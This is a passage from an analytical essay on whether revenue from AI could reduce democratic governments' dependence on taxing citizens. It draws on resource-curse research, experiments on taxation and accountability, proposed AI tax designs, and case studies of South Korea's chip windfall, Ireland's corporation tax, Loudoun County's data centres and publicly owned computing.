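Brollo and colleagues' explanation is uncomfortable because elections work normally in it. A mayor with a bigger budget can steal more and still provide enough to satisfy voters. The chance to steal also draws weaker candidates into politics, which makes it easier for the mayor to win re-election. But like the first Norwegian result, this finding is about the effect of having more money. It doesn't show that the same mayor would have stolen less if the money had come from a tax increase.

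*Tax Me, but Spend Wisely?* (Gadenne 2017) comes closer to answering that. It studies a Brazilian programme that helps municipalities improve collection of their own taxes. Municipalities joined at different times, so Gadenne could compare changes in those that had joined with changes in those that hadn't yet. The programme raised tax revenue, and the municipalities used the increase to provide more and better school facilities. Increases in federal grants, which they could spend just as freely, brought no such improvement.

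In an earlier draft, Gadenne (2012) attributed the difference to what residents know. They have a fair idea of what they pay in local tax but little idea of what the federal government sends, so a mayor can waste a grant with less risk of anyone noticing. The difference may also arise because mayors who sign up for a programme to improve tax collection already have plans for the money. Comparing early joiners with late ones deals with only part of that problem.

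Colombia provides a similar test with oil. In *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, Martínez (2016) compared increases in municipal revenue from official property revaluations, which raise property tax at a time the mayor doesn't choose, with increases from oil royalties, which rise and fall with the world price. According to an abstract of the published version, reproduced by SUFE, a university in Shanghai, tax revenue did more for education, health and water than the same amount of royalties, even though the royalties were earmarked for those services.

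Martínez suggests that voters may be uninformed about money that doesn't come out of their pockets, or uninterested in it. Publishing the accounts of AI revenue might help if voters are uninformed, but it won't if they know about the money and don't care.

Oil prices can halve in a year, so a sensible mayor won't hire teachers with royalties that may soon disappear. Some of the gap in Colombia may therefore reflect unstable oil income rather than anything to do with voters. Instability is less likely to explain Gadenne's result, because grants tied to population are steadier. AI revenue could be unstable if the government collected it from volatile company profits, or steadier if it collected it under long contracts.

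Windfalls can also lead local governments to tax less. *Spreading Jam Across the National Toast* (Álvarez, Castañeda and Hofstetter Gascón, 2025) examines the effects of Colombia's 2012 change to how it shares royalties among municipalities. Municipalities that lost royalties worked harder to collect taxes, though not enough to make up the loss. Those that gained royalties collected less tax, and their total income did not change. Their dependence share changed as it would for a government that used AI money to cut taxes instead of spending more. *Avoiding a natural resource curse?*, which covers 1,078 Colombian municipalities, found that royalty-producing ones with more efficient administrations made more effort to collect their own taxes.

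The findings from Brazil and Colombia conflict with those from Norway. Norway's stronger institutions could explain the difference. Another possible reason is that the Latin American studies look at taxes that municipalities collect from their own residents, while the Norwegian study mostly doesn't. It is hard to know which matters more until someone repeats the Latin American comparison in a rich country.

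### Oil in American states

Some US states have produced oil and held elections for over a century. *Lessons from Strange Cases* (2008), by Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe, used 73 years of data on the states and case studies of Texas and Louisiana. According to Haber and Menaldo, who are sceptical of the idea of a resource curse, the study found that states that depended on resources had slower growth and less competitive politics.

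Louisiana shows how this can happen under an elected government. Huey Long, governor from 1928 to 1932, raised the tax on extracting oil and gas to pay for free schoolbooks. He also built one of the most powerful political machines in American history and became very hard to oppose.

Still, Louisiana and Texas are awkward examples. For much of the period, Democrats ran nearly every southern state, with or without oil, as a one-party system that kept most Black citizens from voting. Oil may have helped politicians entrench themselves, but it didn't create the one-party system.

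A later study, *Deep Determinants of Corruption?*, narrows the claim further. It uses federal corruption convictions in all 50 states from 1976 to 2012 to argue that resource extraction increased corruption in states that were already corrupt but did not cause it in cleaner ones. Convictions are an imperfect measure, since they also depend on how hard federal prosecutors look for corruption. But if the finding is right, the same AI revenue could do little harm in one American state and a good deal in another.

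### Paying, noticing and feeling that the money is yours

Studies of governments can show that governments treat money from different sources differently, but they rarely show what citizens were thinking. Experiments on citizens can separate three reasons why taxation might make people more demanding. People might resent losing the money, they might know about the revenue because they paid it, or they might feel that public money belongs to them. If the third reason is right, oil or AI revenue could have the same effect as tax.

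*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) reports an experiment with 1,863 people in Indonesia, run as part of a public awareness campaign. Paler varied whether the campaign presented the local government's revenue as a windfall or as taxes, and whether people also received information about how the government spent it. The main finding, according to the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, was that people were more willing to monitor and punish the government when they paid taxes. According to a summary by PoliSciData, this difference disappeared once people had information about spending.

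That second finding suggests that much of taxation's effect comes from making people pay attention. It is the more hopeful finding for AI revenue, since a government or a newspaper can supply information without taxing anybody. The experiment has also held up fairly well. FORRT, which tracks checks of published research, records that a team reanalysing Paler's data reproduced seven of the eight claims it examined.

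Jonathan Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* reports a field experiment in a large Congolese city where most people had never before dealt with a formal tax. A campaign to collect property tax ran in a randomly chosen subset of 356 neighbourhoods. It raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%, and political participation from roughly 16% to 21%. Weigel counted people as participating if they went to a town hall meeting or handed in an evaluation of the government.

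Weigel (2020) estimates that taking part cost the average person about a day's household income, and people in the taxed neighbourhoods spent 43% more on it than people elsewhere.

Paying alone probably doesn't explain the increase in participation. Nearly nine in ten owners in the taxed neighbourhoods paid nothing, so those who did pay could account for the whole increase only if the tax had led more than four in ten of them to participate. Weigel also found that people in taxed neighbourhoods came to believe that the provincial government had more revenue, lost less of it to leakage and had a greater duty to provide services. They seem to have concluded from the tax collector's visit that the government was worth complaining to.

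People in rich democracies already know that. ICTD, a research centre that studies taxation in poorer countries, points out that the campaign was many residents' first encounter with the property tax, and that its effect might fade as they got used to it. With AI revenue, a government would instead stop taxing people who had paid all their lives. Weigel's experiment can't show how quickly they would lose interest, or whether they would at all.

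The clearest null result comes from Ghana and Uganda. In *Taxation without Representation?*, de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues told large samples of citizens about government revenue from taxes, oil or foreign aid, then invited them to sign a petition or donate money to have the spending scrutinised. About half did, and people were no more likely to act over taxes than over oil or aid. In six other experiments in the same countries, de la Cuesta and Milner found no evidence that aid provoked more demands than oil did.

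*Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019) suggests two possible explanations for this result. People in these countries may feel they own all public revenue, wherever it comes from, and so scrutinize oil money as much as tax. Or they may barely notice their taxes, because so much of the money comes from value-added tax hidden in prices. In that case, they scrutinize tax as little as oil money.

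Later experiments give some support to both. *Owning It* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) tested the first idea in Ghana and Uganda, partly through a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of Ugandans. People who felt more strongly that public money was theirs demanded more from the government. *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* (de la Cuesta and colleagues, 2020) argues that value-added tax and other hidden taxes lead citizens to put much less pressure on the government than taxes they pay directly.

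The argument about hidden taxes matters for governments that try to keep taxing citizens as wages shrink. Korinek and Lockwood expect these governments to rely mainly on consumption taxes at first. The dependence share might then stay high even though taxpayers have little idea how much they pay.

All of these experiments measured small acts, such as signing a petition, soon after a prompt. They can identify what gets someone's attention, but not whether that attention lasts until the next election or would worry a minister.

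### Do elections, courts and newspapers do most of the work?

Governments in settled democracies fear losing elections, judges can strike down what they do, and reporters will write about a wasted billion whether it came from wages or from data centres. If these checks are what keep governments honest, someone living in such a democracy might think the source of the money should matter very little.

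The Norwegian figures give this some support. Municipalities were about 1.3 points more efficient when the mayor and deputy mayor came from opposing political blocs, which is about half the efficiency lost with an extra 1,000 kroner per person. Borge and colleagues are cautious about the result because their data covered only two election periods and shared leadership might just mean that local politics was friendly. Still, the result suggests that it helps when political rivals have a say in the budget.

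Elections alone may not be enough to make a government use resource money well. In *Testing the Neocon Agenda* (2009), Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler found that large resource rents combined with competitive elections slowed growth in developing countries, but that checks and balances offset the damage. They were testing something close to the expectation set out in The American Interest's *Survival of the Fattest* (2007), that democracies should handle resource money better than dictatorships because accountable institutions can keep patronage in check. A politician with plenty of rent can win votes by handing it out, unless a court, an auditor or a free press makes that difficult.

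Rich democracies mostly have those checks, so they have good reason to expect a milder version of what happened in Brazil. But even Norway, which was a strong democracy before it found oil, kept taxing its citizens heavily afterwards, so it never became what people worry AI could create, a state that no longer needs its citizens' taxes.

The local studies are also limited because they cover governments that don't control the institutions that check them. A mayor in Norway or Brazil can't rewrite the election law, appoint the supreme court or abolish the national audit office, however much money the town has, because a higher government maintains those institutions. A national government that lived on AI revenue would have no government above it, and it would set the budgets of its own courts and auditors. Borge and colleagues warn against applying their results to national politicians for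 much the same reason.

The evidence is strongest for the prediction that a government with a lot of non-tax revenue will waste some of it, even in a country as well run as Norway. Reasonable evidence from poorer democracies shows that such revenue gets less scrutiny than taxes, which seems to have more to do with what people know about the money than with the pain of paying taxes. This hasn't been shown in rich democracies, and the one good test found no sign of it. The only evidence that elected governments would dismantle the checks on themselves once they no longer needed taxpayers comes from countries where those checks were already weak.

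## What changes when a few AI firms pay a large share of the taxes?

A few AI companies could pay a tax that millions of customers bear through higher prices, so the number of payers doesn't show how much a government depends on its citizens. The number still matters because five companies can bargain with a finance minister, which fifty million customers can't do.

### Taxes on profit

Governments already tax AI companies through the corporate income tax, which applies to profit after deductions and is probably borne mostly by owners of capital. But much of an AI company's return goes untaxed. Korinek and Lockwood point out that companies can deduct both the falling value of their equipment and the interest on their debts, which together come close to exempting the normal return on an investment. If the law also lets companies write equipment off faster than it wears out, the tax rate on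 an investment made with borrowed money can fall below zero, as it could for a data centre full of chips bought on credit.

Most of what remains in the tax base is economic rent, meaning profit above the normal return. That is good for investment, but it makes the corporate tax more like an oil tax than it first appears.

An excess-profits tax targets rent by taxing only profit above a threshold. But Korinek and Lockwood warn that a very high profit may just be the reward for a risky investment that succeeded. Suppose four companies each spend $10 billion developing a model. Three fail and the fourth earns $50 billion. The winner seems to have made $40 billion of excess profit, and a 50% tax on that takes $20 billion. Together, the four companies spent $40 billion and received only $30 billion after tax, so investors who expected the tax would not have funded any of them. The government could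 fix this by refunding half of each loser's $10 billion, but few politicians would want to defend paying failed AI companies.

### Taxes on use

Language models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and AI companies bill many of their customers by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should work out how to tax these sales. Their token tax is a percentage surcharge on the customer's bill, so at 10% a company that charges $1 would owe the government 10 cents. They would exempt companies that use AI to produce something else, as Korinek and Lockwood also recommend, because taxing every stage of production distorts how firms operate.

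The cloud companies that run the models would calculate the tax. They would first try to verify the number of tokens from outside the model, then fall back on a standard rate based on average use, and inspect the model itself only if both methods failed. The tax would be due where people use the AI, so a country could collect it even if no AI companies were based there.

Irwin and colleagues worry about rentier states and want governments to pass token taxes before those governments lose their reasons to look after citizens. They leave open how much of the tax customers would bear, but a surcharge on final use works much like a value-added tax, and consumers bear most of that. If customers do bear the token tax, it is a poor way to reach AI companies' wealth but a fairly good way to preserve citizens' fiscal leverage, because a government living on it would still need people with money to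 spend.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) lists several AI taxes that American politicians and executives proposed in 2026, along with the objections to them. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a fixed charge per token. Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10% surcharge, with the money reserved for displaced workers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a 3% levy on revenue from the use of models.

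The writer Dave Friedman objected to Cuban's version, arguing that the price of a token has been falling about 200-fold a year. A charge of 10 cents on a million tokens that cost $1 is a 10% tax. At that rate of decline, the same tokens would cost half a cent a year later, and the tax would be 20 times the price. AI companies also write the software that divides text into tokens, so they could make it produce fewer. A percentage surcharge avoids both problems. Friedman also objected that taxing domestic AI companies helps foreign ones, and a percentage surcharge would do the same unless the government can make foreign sellers pay it too. People who run a freely available model on their own computers would also escape the surcharge, a problem that Irwin and colleagues consider unsolved.

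A token tax would not raise much yet. A 10% surcharge on $100 billion of sales would bring in $10 billion, about 0.2% of US federal revenue, and exempting business customers would remove a large part of that.

A digital services tax takes a percentage of a company's sales to users in one country, whether or not the company reports a profit there. Britain charges 2% and France 3% on some large internet businesses. Korinek and Lockwood class this as a consumption tax, and evidence from both countries partly supports them, since Amazon responded by raising the fees it charges sellers and Google by adding a surcharge to advertisements.

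Theory predicts that customers should bear less of the tax when a service costs little to run. A company with market power picks the price that maximises:

**(1 − tax rate) × sales − running costs**

If a company has no running costs, a tax on revenue reduces what it earns at every price by the same proportion, so the most profitable price stays the same and the owners bear the whole tax. If each answer from an AI model costs 60 cents to produce, a 3% tax affects the company's pricing as if that cost had risen to about 62 cents, and customers bear some of the tax. AI companies spend heavily on chips and electricity for every answer, so they should pass on more of the tax than a search engine would. This theory is only a rough guide, because Google passed on its tax despite its lower running costs.

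### Taxes on machines

Korinek and Lockwood treat compute taxes and robot taxes, which apply to equipment, as taxes on capital. They would mostly delay both until AI systems themselves consume much of the economy's output. Before then, a tax on chips would discourage people from building data centres. Owners would bear the tax at first, but users would later bear some of it too, because fewer data centres would mean higher prices. The tax would not apply to chips in other countries.

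A tax on AI hardware would also raise a modest sum. If the US had $1 trillion of AI hardware and taxed it at 4% a year, the rate in Korinek and Lockwood's simple model, it would collect $40 billion, less than 1% of federal revenue.

Korinek and Lockwood make an exception for chip manufacturers. If these companies earn monopoly profits, a government can tax those profits heavily without much harm. South Korea is the best example of a country with such companies, and it has needed only its ordinary corporate tax.

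### How licence fees escape

Taxing AI revenue is harder for a country that imports its AI. Suppose a British call-centre company takes in £100 million a year. It spends £50 million in Britain and pays £40 million to an American company for the AI that answers the phones. Britain's 25% corporate tax on the remaining £10 million raises £2.5 million. If a British company owned the AI and it cost nothing to run, the £40 million would also be taxable profit in Britain, and the Treasury would collect £12.5 million in total.

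Wossnig simulates an economy in which this happens on a large scale. The robots in the model stay in the country, but a foreign owner holds the AI's intellectual property and collects a licence fee from the firms that use it. A corporate tax misses the fee because firms deduct it. A robot tax reaches only the robots, and a compute tax only the servers in the country. The taxes that work are those charged at the source of the payment, such as a digital services tax or a withholding tax, which the payer deducts before sending the money abroad. In the example, a 10% withholding tax would recover £4 million.

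Wossnig lists token taxes among the taxes that largely fail to capture the fee, while Irwin and colleagues recommend them to importing countries because they expect such taxes to capture it. The disagreement is mostly about how the tax is designed. A token tax on computing done inside the country would not capture the fee, but a surcharge on sales to local customers is close to a digital services tax.

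The simulation is better evidence of where the money would go than of how much there would be, because Wossnig assumes the size of the fee. In the main runs, it is about an eighth of national output. The average rich country collects 34% of GDP in tax, so Luciani's 40% threshold for a state that lives on outside income would be nearly 14% of GDP. A government that confiscated the entire fee would fall slightly short. If the fee grew to a quarter of output, which Wossnig considers possible as AI companies gain pricing power, the government would need to take just over half of it.

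A country that owns the AI has an easier job, since the profits stay within reach of its ordinary taxes.

### South Korea's chip windfall

Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make the memory chips that AI data centres need. The Korean finance ministry expected their combined operating profit to reach 638 trillion won in 2026, up from 91 trillion in 2025, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026). In June the government expected the two firms to pay around 125 trillion won ($82 billion) of corporate tax in 2027, at least 100 trillion more than in 2025, as Jung reported in *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?* (2026).

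By late August, total national tax revenue looked likely to exceed 600 trillion won in 2027 if the boom continued (Jun, 2026, *Korea set to draw up 'super budget' of over $578 bil*). On those figures, two companies would pay about a fifth of all national tax, up from less than 7% in 2025. The estimates were made two months apart, so the exact share is uncertain, but the increase is large. The finance ministry expects 216.7 trillion won from corporate tax and 180 trillion from income tax (Park, 2026, *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027*). Corporate tax last raised more than income tax in 2012.

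Ordinary Koreans bear little of the two firms' tax, because most of the chips go to customers abroad and foreign investors own roughly half of both companies. The tax is therefore much closer to Mahdavy's external rent than a tax on domestic AI subscriptions would be.

Some of the windfall reaches the treasury through taxes on workers' pay. Jung reports that employees in Samsung's memory division could each receive a bonus of up to 600 million won, about $390,000, in 2026. Partly because of such bonuses, the finance ministry expected income tax receipts to rise by 16.9% that year.

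The firms also keep a lot of money that the state could have collected in tax. Korea lets companies subtract 20% of what they invest in chip plants from their tax bills, compared with 1% for a large company's ordinary investments. Tax credits for investment and research will cost about 27 trillion won across all companies in 2027, according to *韓國27兆半導體稅務減免 引發成果分配與社會回報質疑* (吳, 2026).

In May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief of staff for policy, argued on social media that Korea might be turning into a "technology monopoly economy" and proposed a "national dividend" from the boom. The Taipei Times described the proposal as a tax on AI profits, while Jung described it as a plan to distribute the extra revenue from existing taxes. Kim's suggested uses included pensions, help for young people starting businesses, and basic income for farming and fishing communities.

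Investors had reason to care which version Kim meant, since only a new tax would reduce profits. The KOSPI, Korea's main share index, had been setting records and briefly neared 8,000 points the day after the post. That brief high is poor evidence that the proposal didn't worry investors, because an index can reach a high and fall the same afternoon.

In July, South Korea's government chose a fund over a dividend, announcing a "future response fund" to pay for new industries, reduce inequality and help people in their 20s and 30s (The Next Web, *South Korea plans a ‘future response fund’*, 2026). The plan uses the average growth of tax revenue over the past ten years as the trend. Any revenue the government expects above that trend goes into the fund, and the government can take money out when revenue falls below it (Jun, *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*, 2026).

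The fund also changes who has an automatic claim on tax revenue. Since 1972 local education offices have received a fixed share of domestic taxes, most recently 20.79%, so about a fifth of the windfall would have gone to schools. The government decided to tie school funding to economic growth and the number of children instead. Education superintendents objected, and the budget minister promised that school budgets would not fall.

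The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget, which included the fund, on 2 December 2026. The main opposition party had wanted to use the money to repay debt. Under the compromise, the government may change up to 20% of the fund's spending without parliament's approval, down from the 30% it had asked for, and may use any surplus to redeem government bonds, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026) reports that the fund, now called the Future Fund, should start with 201.5 trillion won. That is about a quarter of the 2027 budget.

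So far the windfall has not made the Korean government less dependent on its citizens' income tax. That tax should cover about 22% of the 2027 budget, up from 21% of the original 2026 budget. The government is saving much of the windfall in a fund, and income tax receipts are rising too. If it later spends the fund, or cuts income tax because the fund exists, income tax will cover a smaller share of the budget.

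South Korea's tax windfall from chipmakers may not last long enough to free the government from dependence on its other taxpayers. When chip prices slumped, corporate tax receipts fell from 103.6 trillion won in 2022 to 62.5 trillion in 2024. The extra revenue could disappear again from 2029, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea’s 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains* (2026).

### Ireland and its three taxpayers

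Ireland has relied on a few companies for a large share of its corporation tax for a decade. Three companies, widely believed to be Apple, Microsoft and the drug maker Eli Lilly, paid almost half of it in 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Government plans to spend almost 90% of corporate tax windfall, says Ifac* (2026). *Fiscal warning* (Turner, 2026) puts the share of the top three at 43% for 2025. Much of the profit comes from selling software, phones and medicines abroad, so foreigners bear most of the tax.

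Ireland's budget watchdog, the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, estimates how much of the country's corporation tax is "excess", meaning more than activity in Ireland can explain. Its *Fiscal Assessment Report June 2026* (2026) puts the excess at €20.0 billion for 2026, about 13% of government revenue. Ireland runs a surplus of €8.7 billion, but without the excess it would run a deficit of €11.3 billion. The council expects that underlying deficit to reach €20.9 billion by 2030.

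Multinationals also pay through their employees. Multinationals in three sectors account for almost €3 of every €10 the state collects in tax and social insurance, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland’s reliance on multinationals extends ‘far beyond’ corporation tax, warns watchdog* (2026). If one of the big three left, Ireland would lose some of its best-paid taxpayers along with that company's corporation tax.

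Irish politicians have mostly spent the money. One of the council's economists calculated in February that the government would save only €1 in every €8 of corporation tax between 2026 and 2030. By December the council was calling this "Jenga budgeting", after the game in which players pull blocks from a tower until it falls. Net spending had grown by an average of 10% a year since 2022, according to The Irish Times' *Ifac accuses Government of ‘Jenga budgeting’ with spending increases* (2026).

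Irish governments still seem to care about their people. They lose elections, and they spend the windfall partly because voters like what it buys. But they face the same temptation as the Norwegian hydropower towns to spend easy money quickly.

The council's chairman, Seamus Coffey, compared the reliance on corporation tax with Ireland's reliance on a single sector in 2006, the year before the Irish property boom ended, according to The Irish Times' *‘Clear echoes’ of Celtic Tiger in Government’s reliance on corporation tax* (2026). When tax revenue from property collapsed, the government raised money from its citizens through a new charge on incomes in 2011 and a tax on homes in 2013. A state that relies on a few companies for revenue can suddenly need to raise it from everyone else.

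### Loudoun County's data centres

Loudoun County in Virginia, outside Washington, has the largest concentration of data centres in the world. It taxes their land and buildings, as most American counties would, and also the computers inside, so it already has something close to a compute tax.

Loudoun County, Virginia, expected close to $900 million in tax from data centres in fiscal 2025, nearly as much as it spends on running everything except its schools. It estimates that data centres pay $26 in tax for every $1 of county services they use. The data centres' owners and their customers around the world bear the tax.

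Residents have gained from this. The county cut its property tax rate from about $1.24 per $100 of value in 2012 to 80.5 cents in 2025. House prices rose a lot over the same period, so many homeowners' tax bills still went up, but those bills would have risen more without the data centres.

The revenue depends on companies continuing to buy new computers. Loudoun values computer equipment at 50% of its purchase price in the first year and 10 percentage points less each year after that, down to 10%. At a tax rate of $4.15 per $100 of that value, $1 billion of new chips brings in about $21 million in the first year and $4 million in the fifth. A company can therefore cut its payments without leaving, by putting its next generation of chips somewhere else. In 2021, the county found that its forecast of data-centre revenue had been about $60 million too high.

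Virginia also exempts data-centre equipment from sales tax to keep the industry, which cost $928 million in fiscal 2023, according to the state legislature's auditors. Loudoun gets its revenue partly because the state gives up this sales tax.

Residents have still objected to the noise, the power lines and the loss of open land. In March 2025 the county board ended the automatic right to build data centres in parts of the county, so each new one now needs a public hearing and a vote. Residents were willing to turn down some of the money that keeps their taxes low. Like the Norwegian towns, though, Loudoun has two governments above it that still tax its residents' wages.

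### Who needs whom?

A Korean office worker who stopped paying income tax would cost the government almost nothing and would probably end up in court. Samsung has more leverage, because a government that expects a fifth of its tax revenue from two companies will consider how any new law would affect them, even if they make no threats. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom called this the privileged position of business. Officials need companies to invest, so they look after companies' interests without being asked.

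A company's leverage depends partly on what it can move. Apple shifted valuable intellectual property to Ireland in 2015, largely by changing which subsidiary owned what, and it could do so again. SK hynix can't move a chip factory, but it can build the next one in the United States, where it and Samsung both have projects under way. AI companies can copy a trained model to another country in hours, but they can't move the data centres and power lines.

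Ireland shows how far a government may go to keep a large taxpayer happy. In 2016 the European Commission ruled that Apple owed Ireland €13 billion in unpaid tax. The Irish government challenged the ruling in court, arguing that it had given Apple no special treatment, but it lost in 2024 and had to take the money. Ireland had defensible reasons, since its reputation for predictable taxes was very valuable, but it is hard to imagine a government doing the same for ordinary workers who owed tax.

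A company can also become too important to punish or let fail. A Korean court sent Samsung's leader, Lee Jae-yong, to prison for bribing a president. The government released him on parole in 2021 and pardoned him in 2022, saying the country needed help to overcome an economic crisis. Samsung paid a much smaller share of national tax then than it is likely to pay in 2027.

The same case shows the state's power over companies, because Lee did go to prison. Governments issue building permits, connect factories to the grid, enforce patents and decide what companies may export. Nam (2026) reports in *Chipmakers face pressure to share ‘excess profits' despite investment pledge* that politicians pressed the Samsung and SK groups to share their profits, even though in June 2026 the groups committed 4,755 trillion won to chip and AI investments that supported the Korean government's regional development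 plans. Companies that could easily leave the country would not have to accept such pressure.

Governments that host the leading AI companies probably have more bargaining power than the companies do, while governments that only buy from them probably have less. An American AI company that moved abroad to escape US tax would still need American chips, customers and investors. A smaller country has to deal with both the company and the US government backing it. Canada cancelled its digital services tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

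Citizens don't automatically gain, whether the companies or the government has more bargaining power. If the companies have more, the government gives more weight to what they want. If the government has more, ministers get a lot of revenue from a few firms that they can pressure in private. Companies want some of the same things as citizens, such as honest courts, reliable electricity and good universities, but they have less reason to care about nursing homes, or about schools in towns where they don't hire.

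Korea gives some grounds for optimism. The opposition party used its seats in parliament to limit what the government could do with the fund, even though two chipmakers were paying for it. Trade unions, farmers and education officials fought over the windfall in public, which suggests that people don't ignore public money just because they haven't paid it themselves. It may have helped that the sum was highly visible and only a few months old. Nobody knows whether Koreans will still be arguing about it after ten years of steady payments.

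### The five tests

The table applies the five tests to each tax as governments would probably design it.

| | Who bears the cost? | Who can withhold the money? | Does it grow with citizens' prosperity? | Do citizens notice it? | Must the legislature vote on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate income tax | Mostly shareholders, often foreign | A few companies | Only if they sell mainly at home | Rarely, except in a boom | To change it |
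| Excess-profits tax | Shareholders | A few companies | Only if they sell mainly at home | Usually, because it is controversial | Yes, and again if it expires |
| Token tax on final use | Mostly users | Users, by buying less or switching | Yes | If it appears on the bill | To change it |
| Compute or robot tax | Owners, then users | Companies, by building elsewhere | Weakly | Rarely | To change it |
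| Digital services tax | Users and owners | Users, companies and their home government | Yes | Rarely | To change it |
| Property tax on data centres | Owners and distant customers | Companies, by not replacing equipment | Hardly | Through lower taxes on homes | Usually every year, locally |

Citizens keep the most leverage under a token tax on final use, provided they pay it from their earnings rather than a state allowance, and the least under taxes on exporters' profits. The third test is the most worrying for Korea and Ireland, because SK hynix's profits depend on how many data centres American companies build, and better Korean schools do very little to change that.

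The taxes that best protect taxpayers' leverage also raise the least money. A 10% token tax on $100 billion of sales would bring in $10 billion even if every business paid it. Korea expects about eight times as much from two companies, using a tax it already had. A finance minister who needed to replace shrinking wage taxes would find it much easier to collect an existing tax from a few large companies, and would not need to persuade voters to pay anything.

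## Could a state live off computing and AI models that it owns?

A state that owned chips, data centres and AI models could get value from them without taxing anyone. It could sell access to them, as cloud companies do, use them for work that it now pays people to do, or offer them directly to citizens, for example as a free tutor or medical adviser. Only sales bring in money, but replacing staff can also make a government less dependent on taxpayers by reducing its wage bill.

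### How much could cheaper staff save?

The saving depends on three numbers:

**saving as a share of spending = share of spending that goes on pay × share of the work AI takes over × (1 − cost of the AI ÷ pay it replaces)**

The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of the US federal government's civilian employees at $271 billion in fiscal 2022. If the cost is now about $300 billion, it is 4% of the $7.40 trillion the government spent in fiscal 2026. Military pay would add two or three percentage points. In the European Union, local, regional and national governments combined spend about 20% of their budgets on pay. The US federal share is much lower mainly because states, counties and school districts employ the country's teachers and police officers.

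| | US federal government | All levels of government in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Share of spending that goes on pay | 4% | 20% |
| Saving if AI does half the work at a fifth of the cost | 1.6% | 8% |
| Saving if AI does all the work for nothing | 4% | 20% |

The middle row is worth about $120 billion a year to the US government, or 6% of its fiscal 2026 deficit.

Most of the rest of the money goes to citizens. Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid take nearly half of US federal spending, and social benefits take more than 40% of public spending in the EU. Cheaper staff make almost no difference to the cost of a pension, since administration is only about 0.5% of Social Security's spending.

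Health care is different because the government mostly pays for work by people it doesn't employ. Medicare and Medicaid account for roughly a quarter of the federal budget. If AI that treated or advised patients directly cut their cost by a fifth, the government would save about $370 billion, three times what it would save by automating half of its own civilian work. Providing AI services to citizens could therefore improve a government's finances more than replacing civil servants would, even if it provided them for free.

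The table also overstates the savings, because public employees pay tax. In the average OECD country, taxes make up about 35% of the cost of employing a single worker on average pay. If AI costing $20,000 replaces an employee costing $100,000 who finds no other job, the government spends $80,000 less but loses $35,000 in tax. It therefore saves $45,000, before paying any unemployment benefit.

Savings on this scale barely change the dependence share. In the earlier example, the government spends $100 billion, of which ordinary citizens bear $65 billion. If it saves $8 billion on staff and cuts their taxes by the same amount, they bear $57 billion out of $92 billion, or 62%. A tax revolt would still stop most of what the government does. The saving matters more if the government also has $30 billion of AI revenue from abroad and uses it to cut citizens' taxes. They then bear 29% of spending,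 compared with 35% without the saving.

### What democracies own so far

The largest public plan in a democracy is the European Union's call for up to seven AI "gigafactories". Four would each have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips and the other three at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). If the EU builds all seven, they would have at least 600,000 chips in total.

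The public would own little of the planned AI gigafactories. EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, says in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) that industry will lead the projects, while the EU and its member states act as an "anchor customer" by buying computing time. Of the planned €30 billion, up to €10 billion would be EU and national money, but Open Future counts only about €1 billion of firm EU money, which member states are expected to match. The rest of the public money depends on an EU budget that governments have yet to agree on. Any profit would go mainly to the companies, so the gigafactories are an expense for European treasuries.

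The EU owns supercomputers and mostly gives away time on them. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking charges nothing for time it awards through its access calls. LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, is free for small AI companies working on new products, while other industrial users can pay for what they use.

The Finnish state owns 70% of CSC, the company that hosts LUMI, and universities and colleges own the rest. CSC, which describes itself as a non-profit operator, had sales of €78.8 million in 2025, lost €2.4 million and proposed no dividend, according to its *Report of the Board of Directors & Financial Statements 2025* (2026). Some of its customers are also its owners, so its sales to them move public money from one account to another. CSC is concerned that government deficits are reducing what these customers can pay.

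CSC also cites a survey estimate that companies using its computers gain benefits worth 11 to 20 times the investment. If all of that were extra profit, Finland's 20% corporate tax would bring in between €2.20 and €4 for every euro invested, and the state would earn more by giving computing away than by selling it. Surveys of users are weak evidence for returns that high. Even if the estimate is right, the state would get its return by taxing successful Finnish businesses, so it would still have a reason to care about them.

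Other democracies have made similar choices:

- In the United States, the National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in 2024, giving researchers free computing from federal agencies and private companies. An official task force had asked for $2.6 billion over six years for a full version.
- California passed a law in 2025 to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The law requires a plan by January 2027, but that part takes effect only once the legislature appropriates money for it.
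- Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model, in 2025. Anyone can download it and use it commercially for nothing, so Switzerland can't charge much for access.
- India approved about $1.25 billion over five years for its AI programme in 2024. Much of the computing belongs to private companies, and the government pays part of the users' bills.

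CSC's accounts show a loss, but none of these projects was set up to earn a surplus, so they are poor evidence about whether a state could profit from AI. State-backed companies in the Gulf, such as Saudi Arabia's Humain and Abu Dhabi's G42, do build data centres to sell computing. But their governments already have oil money to invest, while a democracy without oil would have to start by taxing its citizens or borrowing against their future taxes.

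### Ownership and the resource curse

Some political scientists think the harm done by oil depends on who owns it. Jones Luong and Weinthal (2012), in *The Myth of the Resource Curse*, argue that earlier research missed this because it mainly covered the late 1960s to the early 1990s, when states owned most of the developing world's oil. With so little variation in ownership, researchers could easily mistake the effects of state ownership for the effects of oil.

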